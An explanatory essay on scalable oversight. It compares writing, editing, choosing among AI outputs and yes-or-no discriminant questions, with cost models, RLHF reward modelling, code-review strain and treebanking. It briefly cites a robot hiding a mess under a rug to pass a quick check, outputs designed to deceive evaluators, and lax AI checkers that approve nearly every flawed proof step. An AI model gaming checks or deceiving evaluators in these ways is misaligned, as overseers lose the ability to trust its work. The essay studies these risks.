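# Human oversight of AI by choosing among outputs instead of writing answers

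## Four ways to ask a person for a judgement

Human oversight of an AI system means checking its outputs and using those judgements to train or test it. Broadly, people either write correct answers for the system to copy or choose among answers it has already produced, sometimes through a series of yes-or-no questions. Both take time, and a modern system produces far more text than its developers could pay anyone to read carefully.

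Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks whose outputs are difficult or time-consuming for people to evaluate. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper's running example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its designers would reward it based on how pleased a user would be after inspecting its work closely for a few hours. That would take too long for every training example, so they use a quick check instead, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can pass that check by hiding the mess under a rug.

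In that case, the designers know how to judge the work but lack the budget to do it often. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis to ability. It defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task calls for, and a longer inspection of such a system's work may not settle anything. Ansh, writing on the discussion forum LessWrong, explains that supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce labels that people supply, relies heavily on those people being more capable than the model. Researchers have proposed protocols for when they are not, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using one in production. In the documented practice, people write answers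 or choose among them.

Developers need human judgements because they first train a language model to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which is a different goal from doing what a user asks. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a model at this stage the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with a governor, a senator, an act on internet gambling and a note about the calendar for 2009. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops. Developers also need people to test models. As Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) point out for translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, each input has many correct answers, and the full set is usually unknown, so a program cannot simply compare an output with an answer key.

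### One line of text, four formats

Suppose a translator is translating a line from a Chinese event notice, 活动时间: 2023年4月3日, into English for British readers. The line gives the event date as 3 April 2023. It appears in *MAATS* (2025), which describes a machine-translation system, next to a faulty translation, "Event date: 04/03/2023". A British reader would read that date as 4 March and arrive thirty days early.

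In the oldest format, a person writes a correct output from scratch, called a demonstration. To write the translation "Event date: 3 April 2023", the person has to read Chinese, write English and know the British date format. If they mistype 2023 as 2032, the error looks as plausible as the right answer, and the system learns from it if the demonstration goes into training.

Editing starts from a machine's draft. To correct "04/03/2023", the editor needs the same knowledge of both languages and must also notice that something needs changing. The typical mistake is to leave an error uncorrected, and seeing a draft first can bias the editor towards it, an effect known as anchoring. Skill makes a large difference. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a comparison, across eleven languages, of professional translators with crowd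 workers, who do small paid tasks online. The crowd workers gave machine translations higher marks and did very little editing. The suggested explanation is that they missed subtle differences and tended to accept drafts that were hard to repair.

The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how bad the draft was. In *Involving Language Professionals in the Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Avramidis, Burchardt and colleagues, 2012), professional translators ranked the outputs of four systems and then picked the one that was easiest to edit. Of the outputs they picked, 74% had ranked first or second, 20% third and 6% last. The picks differed from the rankings partly because the study withheld one system's outputs from the editing task even when they ranked first, and partly because a bad translation can be easy to fix. A missing "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence but takes a second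 to put back, and the date in the event notice is an error of the same kind.

In the third format, the person writes nothing and picks among candidates, which are several outputs a system has produced for the same task. The four candidates here might be "Event date: 04/03/2023", "Event date: 3 April 2023", "Activity time: 3 April 2023" and "Event date: 4 March 2023". Picking one of them is called selection, or comparison when there are only two. The person whose answers are used to assess or select outputs is called the judge. This judge does not have to compose English, and many researchers hope that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one, but a judge who cannot read the Chinese cannot tell whether the second or the fourth candidate has the right date. A judge can also make a mistake by weighing the wrong thing. One who dislikes the clumsy "Activity time" may prefer the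 smooth line with the misleading date, and the record will show only which candidate the judge picked, not why.

Freitag and colleagues found a similar preference in a larger study that used scores on a seven-point scale instead of picks. They compared ten English-to-German translations, including a human translation that linguists had reworded as much as they could. Crowd workers placed the reworded translation fifth, behind two machine systems, while professional translators placed it third, ahead of every machine system. The researchers take this as support for the view that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to rate.

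The last format breaks the judgement into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the year 2023?", "Is the month April?" and "Would a British reader understand 3 April?" Answering each one takes less skill than translating, but whoever writes the questions needs much of that skill instead. A judge who sees only "Is the date 3 April?" could in good faith say yes to "04/03/2023", because an American would read it that way. Mistakes can therefore come from missing questions as well as wrong answers.

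*AskQE* (2025) has examples of both outcomes. It automates the format with software that generates questions from the source sentence, answers them from both the source and the translation turned back into English, and looks for answers that differ. A Spanish translation of "it is right in the center of my chest" garbled the last word, and the answer to "Is it exactly in the center of your chest?" changed from yes to no. Another translation said that transit cards required registration with a real name and address, but the original mentioned only the name. The answer to "Is real-name registration mandatory for public transit cards?" was yes for both texts. The extra requirement showed up only in the answer to an open question about what was mandatory.

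Judges must also be able to answer the questions they are asked. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at first asked judges whether an output was "potentially harmful". This required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text, so they asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

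*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally describes every type of feedback as a choice from a set. A demonstration is a choice from all possible outputs, a correction is a choice from the possible changes to one output, and a comparison is a choice between two outputs. A person who compares outputs instead of writing one therefore has a smaller set to search, and someone or something else has decided what is in it.

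### What a judgement costs and how far to trust it

If *n* judges each spend time *t* on an item at wage *w*, and training one judge costs *T* and covers *m* items, the cost per item is *n*(*tw* + *T*/*m*). For example, if three judges each spend two minutes per item at 20 dollars an hour, and each needs three hours of paid training that covers 300 items, an item costs 2.60 dollars, including 60 cents for training. For marking errors in translations, Freitag and colleagues cite an estimate of about one dollar per segment (a sentence or so) with three annotators, but warn that it varies a great deal. Harder material also needs more judgements. They calculate that a reliable ranking of systems takes 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

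"Reliability" can mean either accuracy or agreement, and people often report one as though it were the other. Accuracy is how often a judge's answers match a gold standard, which is a set of carefully checked answers. Agreement is how often judges working separately give the same answer. Agreement is easier to measure because it doesn't require a gold standard.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Ten translated notices are meant for British readers. Six spell out the month correctly, and four give the date in figures with the month first. Three American judges and one British judge say whether the date in each notice is right.

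| | Six correct dates | Four misleading dates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each American judge | accepts all six | accepts all four | 6 of 10 |
| British judge | accepts five, rejects one by mistake | rejects all four | 9 of 10 |

The American judges always agree with one another, and they are wrong on four notices out of ten. The British judge is right far more often but agrees with each of them only half the time. A majority vote would overrule her on every notice where she saw the problem, and a manager who screened judges by agreement would dismiss her.

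In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) report that in an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), hired judges rated a model's summaries highly but the researchers thought the same summaries fairly poor. For their own work, Stiennon and colleagues trained the judges, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking the judges' answers against the researchers' own. Judges then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues were open about using the researchers' opinion of what makes a good summary as the standard.

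Gold standards usually involve a decision of this kind. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark each error with a category, such as "date format", and a severity, then scored each major error as 5 and each minor one as 1. Someone had to choose those weights, and the translators had to decide whether an error such as a misleading date was major.

Agreement figures also need care, because they depend on how many options the judge had. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time when picking among four samples. After correcting for chance, that is about the same as 73% agreement on pairs. Random guessers would agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two, so the agreement above chance, as a share of the maximum possible, is 0.47 for four options and 0.46 for pairs. Low agreement doesn't have to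 mean that the judges were careless, since the options may have been about equally good. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows two summaries of one text that split 22 judges evenly, next to another pair on which the vote was unanimous.

### How the answers train a system

Demonstrations train a model by imitation. Developers adjust the model to make the answers people wrote more probable, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Stiennon and colleagues argue that this objective doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, since inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym both count simply as departures from the written text. It also teaches the model to reproduce poor demonstrations along with good ones.

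Comparisons take a longer route. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts them, together with rankings, among the most common types of feedback. Developers use them to fit a reward model, a second model that reads a task and a candidate and returns a single number, *r*. The difference between two candidates' numbers gives the probability that a judge would prefer A to B:

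P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two outputs have equal scores, the reward model gives each an even chance of being chosen. An output that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the output the judge chose. The penalty is 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%, and the larger penalty changes the scores more.

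The next step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The system writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to look at these answers, so a limited number of judgements can guide a large amount of training. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the system drifts from the model trained by imitation, partly because the reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike its training data.

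Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI followed this recipe to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine outputs at a time, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Reinforcement learning used a further 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Judges preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

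Lambert describes learning from preferences as now one of three parts of later-stage training. The other two are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used for tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Human preferences still matter most for qualities that are hard to measure, such as style.

A reward model learns only which translations judges chose, not which are correct. If the three American judges supply the comparisons, it learns that "04/03/2023" is a good date, and reinforcement learning then won't steer the system away from it. Asking the same judges to evaluate the finished system will not reveal the problem, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls this "perilous". Ouyang and colleagues therefore also hired judges who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same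 rate as the original judges. This is evidence that the system had not merely fitted the quirks of particular contractors. It is weaker evidence about mistakes that both groups might share, since the new judges came from the same vendors.

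## What writing costs and what choosing costs

Checking an answer usually takes less time than writing one. But a judge has to check several candidates, and sometimes none is good enough, so choosing can take longer than writing.

### A simple cost model

Suppose a person needs *w* minutes to write an answer. A judge could instead look at *k* candidates, spend *r* minutes checking each, and find an acceptable one with probability *c*. If there isn't one, the judge has to write an answer after all, on top of the time already spent checking. Writing therefore takes *w* minutes, and choosing takes on average

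k·r + (1 − c)·w

Choosing saves time only when *k·r*, the time it takes to check all the candidates, is less than *c·w*, where *c* is the chance that the judge finds an acceptable one and *w* is the time it takes to write an answer. For example, if writing takes 15 minutes and checking each of four candidates takes 3 minutes, checking always takes 12 minutes. If the judge finds an acceptable candidate 90% of the time and writes an answer otherwise, the average total is 13.5 minutes, which is 1.5 minutes faster than writing every answer. At 70%, the average is 16.5 minutes, so writing would be faster. The break-even point is 80%. In general, *r/w* has to be below *c/k*, so with four candidates and *c* at 80%, checking one candidate has to take less than a fifth of the time it takes to write an answer.

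A judge can save time by stopping at the first acceptable candidate, but then doesn't learn whether a later one was better. If each of the four candidates has the same independent chance of being acceptable, and the judge finds an acceptable one 80% of the time, the judge checks 2.4 candidates on average and the total time falls from 15 minutes to about 10.

The formula still leaves out false acceptances. Let *f* be how much more often choosing lets through a wrong answer than writing does, since writers make mistakes too, and let *d* be the minutes of later work each wrong answer adds. Choosing then takes *k·r* + (1 − *c*)·*w* + *f·d*. The table applies this formula to the same task, with *d* set to an hour.

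| | Checking | Writing after all | Extra errors | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Choosing, *c* = 90% | 12 | 1.5 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Choosing, *c* = 70% | 12 | 4.5 | 0 | 16.5 |
| Choosing, *c* = 90%, 5 extra errors per 100 tasks | 12 | 1.5 | 3 | 16.5 |
| Skimming and always approving, 30 extra errors per 100 tasks | 4 | 0 | 18 | 22 |

Five extra errors per hundred tasks are enough to cancel the saving. The last row is more worrying, because a manager who recorded only time would see four minutes and conclude that this was the best judge on the team. A careless judge's *c* can reach 100%, even though a careful judge's cannot exceed coverage, which is how often at least one candidate is correct.

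### Measured times

The model describes someone who needs a finished answer. A developer who only wants training data can leave out the time spent writing, because a judge can say which of two bad answers is better without producing a good one. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, timed this kind of work at OpenAI. They split novels into passages, and the same trained workers either wrote a summary of a passage or compared two summaries from a model. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary took another 4, and comparing two summaries took 1.5. Including the reading, one comparison took 4 minutes and one written summary took 6.5. When workers made three comparisons per passage, they had to read it only once, and each comparison took 1.8 minutes.

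A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it did significantly better than a model trained on 20,000 demonstrations. At the measured speeds, 10,000 of each takes about 1,380 hours of labour, compared with about 2,170 for 20,000 demonstrations. Both models trained with comparisons began with thousands of demonstrations, so the results support adding comparisons once a model is reasonably good, but don't show that comparisons could replace demonstrations from the start.

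Reading also limits how much time choosing can save. Workers in the same study needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and over an hour more to write a summary. Someone who reads the book to compare two summaries saves only the writing time, about 8% of the total.

Checking and correcting a single draft is the case where *k* is 1. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to label 414 stories that children and adults had told from pictures. Labelling a story means deciding which of 17 elements it contains. The distinctions can be fine. If the dog "wanted to eat" the sausages, the story has a goal, but if it "was grabbing" them, the story has an attempt. The model labelled all the stories in about 3 hours for less than 5 yuan. People then checked its labels at 3 minutes per story, which took about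 21 hours.

Zhao and colleagues compare this total of 24 hours with 69 hours for labelling everything by hand, a reduction of 65%. The 69 hours is an estimate, however, which matches 414 stories at about 10 minutes each. The accuracy of the finished labels is also uncertain, because the model's agreement with human annotators was measured before anyone checked its labels. On a sample of 64 stories, that agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while two annotators working separately reached 0.87. At 3 minutes per story, the checkers had about ten seconds for each element, including the time to read the story.

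Estimates of time saved can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial by the research organisation METR, in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on. The tasks averaged two hours each, and METR randomly chose which ones the developers could use AI tools for. The developers predicted that the tools would cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with them. The trial timed the whole job, including giving the tools instructions and waiting for them, so it cannot show how much of the delay came from checking the tools' output.

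METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In February, METR (2026) called the resulting data an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers were declining to take part if they had to work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured speed-up too small. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both margins of error included no change. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026), METR says that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The 19% slowdown found in early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current tools.

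Faster writing also creates more work for the people who check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product. By April 2026, the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

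The company handled the extra work mostly by checking less of it by hand. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting. Automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

Reviewers who approve a change without comment may still have read it carefully, and there were no obvious signs of trouble. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects and give little information about how hard the code will be to maintain. In the cost model's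 terms, the company cut *r* without a visible rise in *f*, although some errors may not have been found yet.

The same study shows that producing the candidates also costs money, which the model leaves out. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold, so spending on the tool per pull request rose more than tenfold.

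Other evidence suggests that the strain on reviewers extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Comments per thousand lines of code fell for both kinds. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on a survey of developers, warns that the extra volume can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. It places the software company StrongDM at the far end of the debate, because StrongDM tells its coding agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

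### What a choice teaches a model

Reward models turn score differences into probabilities using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula published in 1952. If candidates A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the odds of a judge preferring A to B are e^(s_A − s_B). Suppose A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C. The odds are then about 2.7 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, and they multiply to e², or about 7.4 to 1, for A over C. The model can therefore predict comparisons that nobody has made, so developers need judgements on only a small share of all possible pairs.

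The prediction relies on judgements fitting a single ranking, but judgements from different people may not. Suppose one judge ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. The closest fit gives all three candidates the same score, as though the judges had no preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, note that disagreement between raters often produces such cycles and that the Bradley-Terry assumption is unreasonable for pooled judgements, although they use it for most of their paper.

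Each comparison also carries little information. It has two possible answers, so it conveys at most one bit, and less if the answer is predictable. When judges prefer one option 88% of the time, a comparison conveys 0.53 bits on average. Comparisons among the same candidates also overlap, so together they convey less than one bit each. Three candidates form three pairs but have only six possible orders, so ranking them conveys at most 2.6 bits. Ranking nine candidates covers 36 pairs but conveys at most 18.5 bits. Wu and colleagues estimate that a demonstration potentially conveys thousands of bits.

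Their comparisons were as useful as demonstrations, even though each comparison provides only one bit of information. This is probably because most of the information in a demonstration concerns its exact wording, and many other wordings would have been just as good. The one bit in a comparison indicates which output is better. Since the model produced those outputs, comparisons can correct the mistakes it actually makes.

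Comparisons can also train a model to produce better answers than its judges could write. Imitation trains a model to reproduce what the judge writes. If the model instead produces varied candidates, it will sometimes produce one better than the judge would have written, and the judge only has to recognise it. For example, someone who cannot write a database query may still recognise the right result. Training then makes similar outputs more common, so the next batch of candidates starts from a higher level. This works only as long as the judge can tell which output is better. Otherwise, the choices reflect chance or whatever else the judge happens to like.

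There is some, though limited, evidence that a model trained on people's choices can write better answers than people do. Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on comparisons until judges preferred its summaries to human-written ones. But as Wu and colleagues point out, the human-written summaries came from Reddit and were often poor. Wu and colleagues' own model, which learned from trained workers, wrote summaries of whole books that were on average still far below the human standard.

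Swamy and colleagues investigate why developers train a reward model at all, when they could adjust the language model directly to favour the outputs that people chose, as the popular method direct preference optimisation does. The reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and the text that the language model writes during reinforcement learning adds none. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two approaches produce the same language model under ideal conditions, where both can represent the same set of preferences and training always finds the best solution.

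In practice, the indirect route, through a reward model, works better. Swamy and colleagues tested both routes on summaries, using the same comparisons and the same training algorithm. For the indirect route, the system wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair. The language model GPT-4o then judged the results, and the indirect route won 10 to 12 percentage points more often. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller fractions of the human data.

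One proposed explanation is that a rule for judging summaries is simpler than the skill of writing them, so a reward model can learn the rule from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among writing models that do well by some simple rule, instead of among all possible ones. One piece of evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the writing model picked out the best summaries almost as well as a reward model of the same size as the writing model.

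If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as complicated as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In one, the summaries were only two words long, which makes writing nearly as simple as judging, and the indirect route gained at most about one percentage point. In the other, the score was the overlap with a particular human-written summary, and the indirect route gained nothing. A reward model could judge well there only if it had learned that summary, and a system that had learned it could simply copy it. Both results fit the explanation, but they come from a single kind of task, and GPT-4o supplied the preferences for the two-word test. They also concern what is easy for a reward model to learn, which may differ from what is easy for a person to check.

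### Easier, or easy enough?

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, gives the most prominent defence of choosing over writing in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, so people should spend their time evaluating the work of AI systems, including AI safety research, instead of doing that work themselves. Some of his examples come from computer science, where most researchers believe that many problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. He also points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play in it, and that shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build.

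Leike's example closest to oversight is academic review. Writing a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions, which Leike finds impressive given the difference in effort. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. The example shows that brief reviews help predict what other reviewers will think, but it is much weaker evidence that they identify sound research, because reviewers can agree and still be wrong.

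Leike himself gives exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether someone else has forged it. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot check what is in them without laboratory equipment, and the market is full of poor products. He also expects work designed to deceive the evaluator to be much harder to check. If code is unsafe to run because it might contain a hidden attack, he thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw. In the cost model, *r* would then be larger than *w*, and no number of good candidates would make choosing worthwhile.

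The main objection is that evaluation can be easier than generation without being easy enough to save time. Evaluation is easier whenever *r* is less than *w*, but choosing saves time only when *r/w* is below *c/k*. If checking takes half as long as writing, a judge who checks two candidates in full saves no time. False acceptances lower the threshold further, and in research they can waste a lot of work. Psychologists spent years building on published findings that later failed to replicate. Reading a paper takes a few hours, and that had not been enough to settle whether the findings were true.

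The comparison with writing also stops being useful for tasks that people cannot do at all, because there is no *w* to save. The question is then whether a judge can be accurate enough at a price somebody is willing to pay. Leike's examples do little to settle this, since most concern work that some people can already do well. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he repeated that evaluation should be easier for alignment research in particular. He also described an experiment in which people had to tell working code from faulty code without running it, and remarked that "humans are not that great at it".

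How much easier it is to check work than to do it depends on what is being checked. Osano (2026) makes this argument about university mathematics in *Ascertaining Learning*. Some checks are easy and have a clear end, while others require nearly the same competence as doing the work. A student can check the solution of an equation by substituting it back in, but needs to understand modelling to check whether the equation was a sensible model of the problem. Osano concludes that students should delegate to AI only what they can independently verify. This is an argument about teaching and not an experimental result, but it suggests that asking which parts of a task can be checked easily and reliably is more useful than asking whether evaluation is easier in general.

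Checking mathematical proofs carefully can take a long time. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025), experts graded 200 solutions that AI models had written to recent competition problems, most of which asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. Most of the graders had advanced degrees, and they could refer to the official solutions. The work still took over 500 hours, including three rounds of review. That is at least two and a half hours per solution, or about 16 minutes for each of the 1,860 steps.

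### When models do the checking

Because people cannot grade at that pace for long, developers would like other models to do it. Pandit and colleagues had 29 models label each step as correct or wrong, then compared the labels with the experts' grades. The experts had marked 42% of the steps as wrong, so a model that approved everything would have been right 58% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, they averaged the share of correct steps a model approved and the share of wrong steps it caught, which gives a model that approves everything a score of 50%.

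OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with an average of 86.5% across two rates: the share of correct steps it passed and the share of wrong steps it caught. The older GPT-4.1 averaged 56.2%. Pandit and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of the two rates, so each rate can be calculated from the two averages. GPT-4.1 passed about 98% of correct steps but caught only about 14% of wrong ones. The weaker models mostly failed in this way, marking nearly every step as correct. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

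A system trained against such a checker could earn approval for almost any proof. Good results on easier problems would also have given the developers little warning. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model built to check mathematical steps, scored 78.3 at finding the first mistake on an earlier benchmark that consisted mostly of problems with a single final answer. It scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

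## Narrowing many candidates with yes-or-no questions

Checking candidates one by one becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. A judge can instead answer yes-or-no questions about how they differ. Each question is about a discriminant, a property that some candidates have and others lack, so either answer rules out some of them. Computational linguists developed this method for grammatical analysis, where one sentence can have thousands of possible analyses.

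The candidates come from a parser, a program that lists the structures a grammar allows for a sentence. Even "the dog barks" has two, because it can be a statement about a dog or a noun phrase about several barks, built like "the church bells". *Using Treebanking Discriminants as Parse Disambiguation Features* (Chowdhury, Zhang and Kordoni, 2009) gives this example to show how much a single answer can settle. If the judge accepts "the dog" as the subject of "barks", software can infer without further questions that "barks" is a verb, "dog barks" is not a compound noun, and the whole text is a sentence.

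### The TreeBanker

*The TreeBanker* (Carter, 1997) describes a tool that presents yes-or-no questions to people who are not experts in the grammar. Carter worked at the research institute SRI International on a system for translating speech. To learn which analysis to prefer, the system needed several thousand sentences with the right analysis marked, and a new set for each subject area. Reading the analyses directly was tedious even for experts, because a sentence could have dozens, most of them combinations of the same few choices, written in a notation designed for computers.

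Carter's main example, from a collection of air-travel queries, is "Show me the flights to Boston serving a meal". The parser found six analyses, which differ in three ways. "Serve" can mean "provide" or "fly to", as in "does United serve Dallas?" "To Boston" can modify "flights" or "show". If it modifies "flights", "serving a meal" can describe either the flights or the showing, as in "show me the flights while you're serving a meal".

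| Analysis | "to Boston" belongs with | "serving a meal" describes | "serve" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flights | the flights | provide |
| 2 | flights | the flights | fly to |
| 3 | flights | the showing | provide |
| 4 | flights | the showing | fly to |
| 5 | show | no separate choice | provide |
| 6 | show | no separate choice | fly to |

The TreeBanker breaks each analysis into small properties, such as the sense of a word, the words that form a phrase, or a link between two words. "Serving a meal" is a verb phrase in all six analyses, so that property cannot separate them. Another 27 properties can, and the TreeBanker displays 15 that a non-expert can understand. This is far more than the three real differences, but the longer list lets the judge pick whichever questions are easiest. The software then fills in the other answers with four rules:

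1. If the judge rejects a property, every analysis that has it is wrong.
2. If the judge accepts a property, every analysis that lacks it is wrong.
3. If only wrong analyses have a property, the answer for that property is no.
4. If all the remaining analyses have a property, the answer for that property is yes.

Suppose the judge accepts "the flights to Boston serving a meal" as a noun phrase. Only analyses 1 and 2 contain that phrase, so rule 2 removes the other four. The link between "show" and "to Boston" now appears only in wrong analyses, so rule 3 rejects it. Both remaining analyses link "flights" with "to Boston", so rule 4 accepts that link. The judge doesn't have to decide whether "serving a meal" is an adverbial phrase, which Carter considers a trickier question. The judge then only has to choose the meaning of "serve", and clicking "provide" leaves only analysis 1.

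Rule 1 is true by definition. The other three assume that exactly one analysis on the list is right, which is not true of every sentence.

The method saves the judge more work when a sentence has more analyses. One query, which asks for the earliest flight "that has no stops from Washington to San Francisco on Friday", has 154 analyses and 318 discriminants. When the judge accepts everything from "the earliest flight" to "on Friday" as one noun phrase, 20 analyses remain. Accepting "that has no stops" as a relative clause removes another 18. The last two are both correct for translation, so the judge has dismissed 152 wrong analyses with two selections in less than 15 seconds.

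After a few days' practice, a non-expert with some awareness of language could judge about 40 sentences an hour. The most practised user reached about 170 an hour. At that speed, 20,000 sentences take about three weeks of work. Experts still had to decide perhaps 1% of the sentences and check some of the others. Carter reports how fast the method is, but not how often the chosen analyses were right.

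They also leave out the work of writing the grammar. The TreeBanker works only if somebody has already written a grammar that covers the subject area and usually allows the correct analysis. Carter considers the tool much quicker and less demanding than the manual method behind the Penn Treebank, a large collection of analysed English text, but acknowledges that the need for a grammar is "non-trivial". Experts do most of their work before the judge sees any sentences, and that effort is worthwhile only if the grammar is then used on a great many sentences.

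### How many questions are enough

If a yes-or-no question splits the remaining candidates evenly, either answer eliminates half of them. Starting from *n* candidates, *d* such questions leave *n*/2^*d*, so it takes about log2(*n*) questions to reach a single candidate, and doubling *n* adds just one question. *Discriminant Ranking for Efficient Treebanking* (Zhang and Kordoni, 2010) gives the example of a sentence with 5,000 analyses, which needs only about 12 decisions. Halving 5,000 twelve times leaves one or two analyses.

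Most real questions divide the candidates less evenly. One sentence in Zhang and Kordoni's newspaper text, "Ms. Haag plays Elianti", has 15 analyses. Only four of them treat "Ms. Haag" as the subject of everything that follows, so asking whether this is right leaves four analyses after a yes and 11 after a no. If all 15 are equally likely to be right, an average of 9.1 remain, compared with 7.5 for the most even split.

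In general, if a property holds for a share *p* of equally likely candidates, the answer conveys this many bits:

H(p) = −p·log2(p) − (1 − p)·log2(1 − p)

The average number of questions is roughly log2(*n*)/H(*p*). For 5,000 candidates, this gives the figures below, with the last row counted directly.

| Share of remaining candidates with the property | Questions on average | Questions if every answer rules out the smaller group |
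|---|---|---|
| Half | 12 | 13 |
| A quarter | 15 | 30 |
| A tenth | 26 | 81 |
| A single candidate | 2,500 | 4,999 |

Asking about one candidate at a time is the same as looking through the whole list. Questions that separate a quarter of the candidates from the rest are, on average, nearly as efficient as questions that split them in half, although an unlucky judge needs more than twice as many.

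Judges can also need fewer than log2(*n*) decisions. Tanaka, Bond and colleagues measured this in *High Precision Treebanking* (2005) with three native speakers of Japanese, who each chose analyses for 5,000 dictionary definitions. They needed around 5 decisions for a sentence with 100 analyses, where log2(*n*) is 6.6, and around 7 for a sentence with 1,000, where it is 10.

One likely reason is that the judges choose which questions to answer. Someone who reads a sentence usually understands it immediately and can then look for a property that the intended analysis shares with few others. In Carter's query about the earliest flight, the long noun phrase appeared in only 20 of the 154 analyses. A program that treated all 154 as equally likely would have assigned a low probability to a yes and selected a question that split the list more evenly. The judge already knew the answer was yes, so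 one click removed 87% of the list.

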